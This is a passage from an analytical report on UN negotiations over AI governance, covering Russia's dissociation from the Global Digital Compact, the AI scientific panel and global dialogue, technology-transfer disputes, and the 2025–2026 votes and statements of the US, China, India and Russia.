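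| Russian objection | Who made it | Text concerned | Bearing on the panel and the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supranational bodies to regulate AI | Delegation, 29 February | None yet; the AI chapter was empty | Neither body can regulate |
| Non-governmental bodies on a par with governments | Vershinin and Chumakov | Compact | Indirect: the dialogue is open to them |
| Review mechanisms with unclear mandates | Vershinin | Compact | Unclear; he named no mechanism |
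| Stronger UN human rights office | Vershinin and Chumakov | Mainly the Pact | None |
| Faster nuclear disarmament | Vershinin and Chumakov | Pact | None |

The complaint about non-governmental bodies is the most relevant to the AI provisions. A few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and the largest are American. If these companies took part as equals of governments, the United States could in effect be represented twice, by its diplomats and by its industry. Governments that have no such companies would lose influence, and a company has no duty to the people of a country where it only sells a service.

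The adopted Compact does not go that far. It invites companies and civil society into a dialogue that takes no decisions, and it left governments to negotiate the rules for that dialogue. Excluding the engineers who build AI systems would also make the discussion less informed. Chumakov complained in October that the role of non-governmental organizations in redrafting the Pact was unclear. Civil society groups had complained that summer that they were being kept at a distance from the talks on the Compact.

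Vershinin's criticism of review mechanisms is harder to assess because he did not say which ones he meant. He may have meant the Compact's general follow-up, including its high-level review. His description fits the scientific panel poorly because the panel reviews evidence about AI, not the conduct of governments.

### What dissociation changed

Dissociation put Russia's disagreement on record but did not change the Compact's wording or status, or its commitments to create the panel and start the dialogue. The Compact was non-binding, so dissociating did not free Russia from any legal duty. Russia kept its seat and vote in the Assembly and could take part in the negotiations on how the panel and dialogue would work. It also stayed involved in UN work on AI. Sputnik reports that in November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI that Russia had drafted.

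UN diplomats often settle arguments by copying "agreed language", wording that all governments have accepted before. Vershinin said the provisions on which there was no consensus imposed no obligations and could not automatically be copied into other UN documents. Chumakov added that UN officials should not treat them as guidelines for action. In later negotiations, Russian diplomats can cite these statements to reject the argument that a phrase should be accepted simply because it appears in the Compact.

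Other governments need not accept Russia's position and can keep citing the Compact. The Secretary-General can still carry out the Compact's requests to him, because they come from the Assembly as a whole. Russia also left the scope of its dissociation vague. Vershinin said it applied "especially" to the points he listed, and neither he nor Chumakov cited a paragraph of the Compact. On 7 October, Iran's delegate listed ten provisions of the Compact that his government could not accept, none of them from the paragraphs on the panel or the dialogue.

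Russia supported some parts of the Summit's documents. Vershinin welcomed their provisions on wider access to technology and on closing the digital divide, and he endorsed the separate Declaration on Future Generations. Chumakov said Russia was ready to work on the parts that had consensus.

### Nebenzia at the Security Council

In a Security Council debate on 19 December, chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Vassily Nebenzia supported a coordinating role for the UN on AI, as a counterweight to what he called non-inclusive formats and ad hoc coalitions. According to the UN Security Council's record, he wanted universal agreements in which states play the lead role and negotiate as equals. He cited the declaration that the BRICS group of emerging economies had adopted at its October summit in Kazan.

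The Russian envoy spent much of the speech attacking the United States, which he accused of writing rules for others and exempting itself. His example was the American AI resolution of March, which called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. On 11 December the US Commerce Department had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, including the facial recognition firm NtechLab. TASS's *Russia's UN envoy criticizes US for double standards on AI technologies* focused on this part of the speech. The example shows a conflict between open markets and American sanctions policy, but it is weaker evidence about the Compact, which does not regulate sanctions.

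Nebenzia also argued that unequal access to technology was one of the main threats in the development of AI. He cited a forecast that global public investment in AI could reach $632 billion by 2028 and said most developing countries lacked the resources to keep up. He said Russia would offer them technical help and joint projects, and that AI systems should take account of each country's culture and traditions.

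Nebenzia said the Summit, from which Russia had partly dissociated itself three months earlier, had already outlined how the UN system would deal with AI, and that the Security Council was not part of the arrangement. He said AI was a global issue and it would be wrong to confine it to the Council's 15 members. He preferred to address military uses in existing disarmament forums, and he thought it too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

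He was relying on the Summit's outcome to keep AI out of the Council and named neither the panel nor the dialogue, so the remark does not amount to endorsing either. It does suggest that he accepted the wider UN membership as the right group to discuss civilian AI. No known letter or speech by Nebenzia from 2024 mentions the Compact by name. The criticisms of its text came from Vershinin and Chumakov.

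## Where the four governments disagreed and what later votes showed

In their 2024 speeches, the envoys disagreed about whether AI needs new UN bodies, whether governments alone should make the decisions, and on what terms developing countries should get the technology. The Compact did not settle these disputes. China, India and Russia accepted the Assembly's decision to set up the panel and the dialogue. The United States did not block the resolution in August 2025, but it voted against appointing the panel's members less than six months later.

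### New bodies or existing ones

American officials thought existing agencies could handle most of the work on AI, while the G77 and China would accept new bodies that filled a gap. The co-facilitators proposed four new institutions in April 2024, and negotiators kept two of them largely unchanged.

| | Zero draft, April | Rev.2, 26 June | Adopted text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Included | Annual reports on impact and risk | No reporting schedule; opportunities added to impact and risk |
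| Global dialogue | Included | Annual meeting of member states | No set frequency; open to "all relevant stakeholders" |
| AI fund | Target of $100 million | Secretary-General to establish it; no target | Secretary-General to suggest voluntary financing options |
| Coordination office | Proposed | States commit to establish it | Secretary-General to submit a proposal |

The provision for the fund was weakened the most. The fund no longer had a target in the United Nations text of Rev.2, and by September it was only one recommendation for the Secretary-General to take into account. The weaker wording on the office made little practical difference, because the Assembly established one anyway.

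Another edit, which may matter more for AI safety, removed a commitment by governments to support safety standards. In Rev.2, states said they would support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The adopted text instead refers to sharing best practices and promoting common understanding, though it still calls on standards organizations to work on safety.

Most of these edits matched what American officials wanted, but that does not prove the officials caused them. The drafts do not name who proposed the changes, and Christopher Lu claimed no credit for them when he spoke in October. The EU shared Washington's doubts about the fund. Its representative called the fund "only one potential option" that same day, according to the UN General Assembly record. Cuba's delegate, by contrast, wanted the Secretary-General to put forward concrete proposals for a fund without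 delay.

Because the panel has begun work, the question of duplication can now be partly checked. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. According to a machine-made transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that the panel's preliminary report cited and relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had also chaired. That gives some support to the American worry about duplication. However, the panel's 40 members come from 33 countries, and its seven working groups also cover labour, culture and human rights.

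The first full annual report, due in 2027, will be a better test of whether the Americans were right about duplication. They will have been right if governments learn little from the annual report that they could not have learned from ITU, UNESCO or the safety report.

### Who takes part in decisions

Russian diplomats objected to non-governmental bodies having equal standing with governments, while American diplomats wanted companies, scientists and civil society involved. The edits made between June and September moved the text partly towards each position. Rev.2 described the dialogue as a meeting of member states that would receive "inputs" from others, whereas the adopted text involves those others directly. But under Rev.2, the next co-facilitators were to consult governments and stakeholders alike on the rules for both bodies, while the adopted text requires "an intergovernmental process"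 in which stakeholders are only consulted.

States also disagreed about how to negotiate. Speaking for the like-minded group on 7 October 2024, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said its 16 members had consistently asked for line-by-line negotiation. They did not want successive drafts by co-facilitators to become a precedent. China and Russia belonged to the group, but India did not. Line-by-line talks would have let each delegation see who was asking for what, but they would have been slow and made it easier for a few states to hold up a passage that most accepted.

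Akram also gave the clearest public account of who broke silence, saying that "a number of delegations, including the like-minded group" had formally objected to some provisions by doing so. China and Russia were therefore party to a group objection to some part of the Pact or its annexes. The five numbered paragraphs he criticized were all in the Pact itself and covered subjects such as trade and climate finance.

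No known public record shows which states broke silence on which paragraphs of the Compact in July and August. The objections that delegations sent to the co-facilitators would show this. Without them, any claim that one of the four governments blocked or rewrote an AI paragraph at that stage is a guess.

Since then, outside organizations have taken part in the dialogues, but governments have remained in charge. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that, under the 2025 resolution, each dialogue includes a multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 1,000 stakeholder organizations joined delegations from 163 countries at the first dialogue. The governments of El Salvador and Estonia chaired that meeting, and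 its outcome was a co-chairs' summary.

The resolution also requires the co-chairs of the second dialogue to hold intergovernmental consultations. How much companies and civil society can influence those consultations will be a harder test of whether their place in the dialogue matters.

### Technology transfer and chip controls

Developing countries wanted help obtaining advanced technology, but the United States wanted the technology's owners to remain free to refuse to share it. Lu told the Assembly on 7 October that his government took the Pact's language on technology transfer to mean "voluntary" transfer on mutually agreed terms. Britain's delegate took the same position.

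The Compact's passages on technology transfer use the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" but do not describe the transfer as voluntary. Rev.2 used the phrase three times in its chapter on the digital economy, and the adopted text added it to the Compact's principles. The word "voluntary" matters because a government can sometimes force an owner to share technology, for instance through a compulsory licence, which lets others use a patented invention for a fee without the owner's consent. Lu's reading was meant to exclude such measures.

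In their own requests, the G77 and China did not say that technology transfer should be voluntary or on agreed terms. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in February, lists it among the priorities for cooperation. In June the group asked the panel how to address barriers related to intellectual property. Egypt's delegate had similarly regretted in October 2024 that states could not agree on more ambitious language about flexibility in intellectual property rights.

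Speaking for the like-minded group, Akram regretted that the negotiators had dropped agreed language on an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for scientific and technological development. The Compact still contains almost the same words, but they describe a digital environment in which small businesses can compete, not scientific cooperation between countries.

American export controls help explain why that wording matters. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Even if a Chinese buyer and an American chipmaker agree on a price, the government can block the sale by refusing a licence. Lu's condition protects sellers who do not want to share, but it does not help a buyer when the government stops a willing seller from delivering.

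A promise of non-discriminatory treatment would have been more useful to that buyer's government. It would not have bound Washington, but Chinese and Russian diplomats could have cited it against controls that single out particular countries. Neither Akram nor Lu mentioned chips in October, so the link to chips is an inference. Nebenzia came close to drawing that link in December, when he contrasted the American resolution's language on non-discrimination with the blacklisting of Russian technology firms.

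The best argument for the controls is that the same chip can train a medical model or a military one. The Compact covers only non-military matters, so it provides no way to tell which use a buyer intends. The argument is weaker when a refusal to sell depends more on a country's politics than on any identifiable risk.

China is also better placed in AI than its alliance with developing countries might suggest. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced semiconductors, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Many other countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control.

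Evidence about chip export licences would help settle this dispute, but more negotiation over adjectives will not. The useful details are which countries applied, which ones the exporting government refused, and why. Evidence that voluntary transfers reach countries that cannot pay commercial prices would also help.

### Consensus in August 2025

Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work. Ressa later said the panel's independence was contentious in those talks because developing countries knew what it meant to depend on systems they did not build and could not inspect.

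The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. It provides for a panel of 40 experts that reports annually and a yearly dialogue of up to two days, which alternates between Geneva and New York. The resolution restored the yearly schedule that was in Rev.2 but left out of the Compact.

Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no separate comment on the AI resolution from any of the four delegations.

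The lack of an American objection on AI is significant because the United States was willing to stand alone on another resolution that same morning. Its representative asked for a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. She complained that the work duplicated the UN's own, and the United States cast the only vote against.

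### The vote of February 2026

American opposition became public within a month. On 24 September 2025, in a Security Council debate on AI, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of the technology. Member states launched the dialogue the next day, according to IISD. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* says the United States was the only country to push back.

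On 12 February 2026 the Assembly considered the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. The American representative asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

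The UN's summary names only those four countries, so China, India and Russia either voted in favour or were among the 72 of the Assembly's 193 members that did not vote. China almost certainly voted in favour, because its representative afterwards asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. India belongs to the G77, which supported the appointments and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The UN's country-by-country voting record would show how India and Russia voted.

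| | Vote on the panel's members, 12 February 2026 | Message to the panel, 19 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | No speaker in the transcript |
| China | Neither against nor abstaining; almost certainly in favour | Give practical recommendations and help close the digital divide |
| India | Neither against nor abstaining | Keep to the mandate and avoid prescribing policy |
| Russia | Neither against nor abstaining | Stay politically neutral and out of military matters |

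Ukraine abstained over one expert, whom Russia had nominated to the panel. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about this expert, who he said had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. Russia had made the nomination despite dissociating itself from the Compact, which created the panel.

### A new administration and a new argument

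Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president on 20 January 2025, and the February vote clearly reflected the new administration's views. Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But the change of president does not fully explain the vote, because the new administration had been in office for seven months when it let the resolution pass.

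Biden's officials had also resisted new UN bodies, but mainly because they feared duplication. In February 2026 the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. A government worried about duplication could come to support a panel that filled a real gap, but filling a gap would not answer the objection that AI lies outside the UN's competence.

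Her warning against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technology hardly applies to the panel, which can do neither. Her more serious argument was that these technologies would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. The country in the lead has less to gain from shared scientific advice than most others, and it may fear that the advice will later become a basis for rules. But she objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves a little room for accepting a different one.

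The US representative introduced her objection with the phrase "with sovereignty in mind". India and Russia had used similar language in 2024, and the G77 still wants international AI frameworks to uphold national sovereignty. Washington, however, treats sovereignty as a reason to keep the UN out of AI governance.

### China, India and Russia in 2026

Fu Cong maintained the position he had taken in 2024. In May 2026, China published his remarks to the AI capacity-building coalition it leads with Zambia. In them, Fu supported a central UN role and promised to advance the panel and the dialogue. He said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". He also reported that the coalition had held three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states.

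At the Assembly's meeting with Ressa and Bengio on 19 June, China and India differed in a way that had not been apparent in the 2024 talks. China's representative hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations. He also said the world did not want to see an "AI Iron curtain", and called for countries to share open-source technology.

In the Indian mission's text of his speech, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), Parvathaneni Harish asked the panel to keep strictly to its mandate, give opportunities as much attention as risks and avoid "policy prescription". India had said much less in April 2024, when its delegate only took note of the proposal. Harish's request to avoid policy prescription was in some tension with the G77 statement he endorsed in the same speech, which asked whether the panel's report would include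 "concrete and actionable recommendations".

Bengio's answer favoured India. He said the panel made no recommendations, because they would quickly politicize it. That restraint should help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with one another. It also means a country without its own specialists may receive sound evidence and not know how to act on it.

Russia's representative, whom the transcript does not name, wanted the panel's work to follow resolution 79/325, stay politically neutral and deal only with non-military uses of AI. He did not question the panel's existence. He was concerned that a small group of states controlled the infrastructure and expertise needed for AI, and he asked how people could keep control of systems that help to build their own successors. Bengio confirmed that the report left out military applications, and said scientists did not yet know how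 to ensure that AI systems follow instructions.

The first global dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN there, again called the UN the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. Both developing countries that must choose between American and Chinese systems and Chinese companies looking for customers have an interest in that right.

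The Tribune's headline suggests that India's minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called for human oversight, respect for human rights and safeguards against misuse. Xinhua's coverage of the meeting quotes no American or Russian delegate. Anything delegates from either country said should be in the UN's session recordings or in machine-made transcripts such as UN Transcripts' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, which covers the closing plenary.

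As of December 2026, the United States was not known to have softened its February objection. Russia's AI resolution cleared an Assembly committee in November. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the Geneva meeting.
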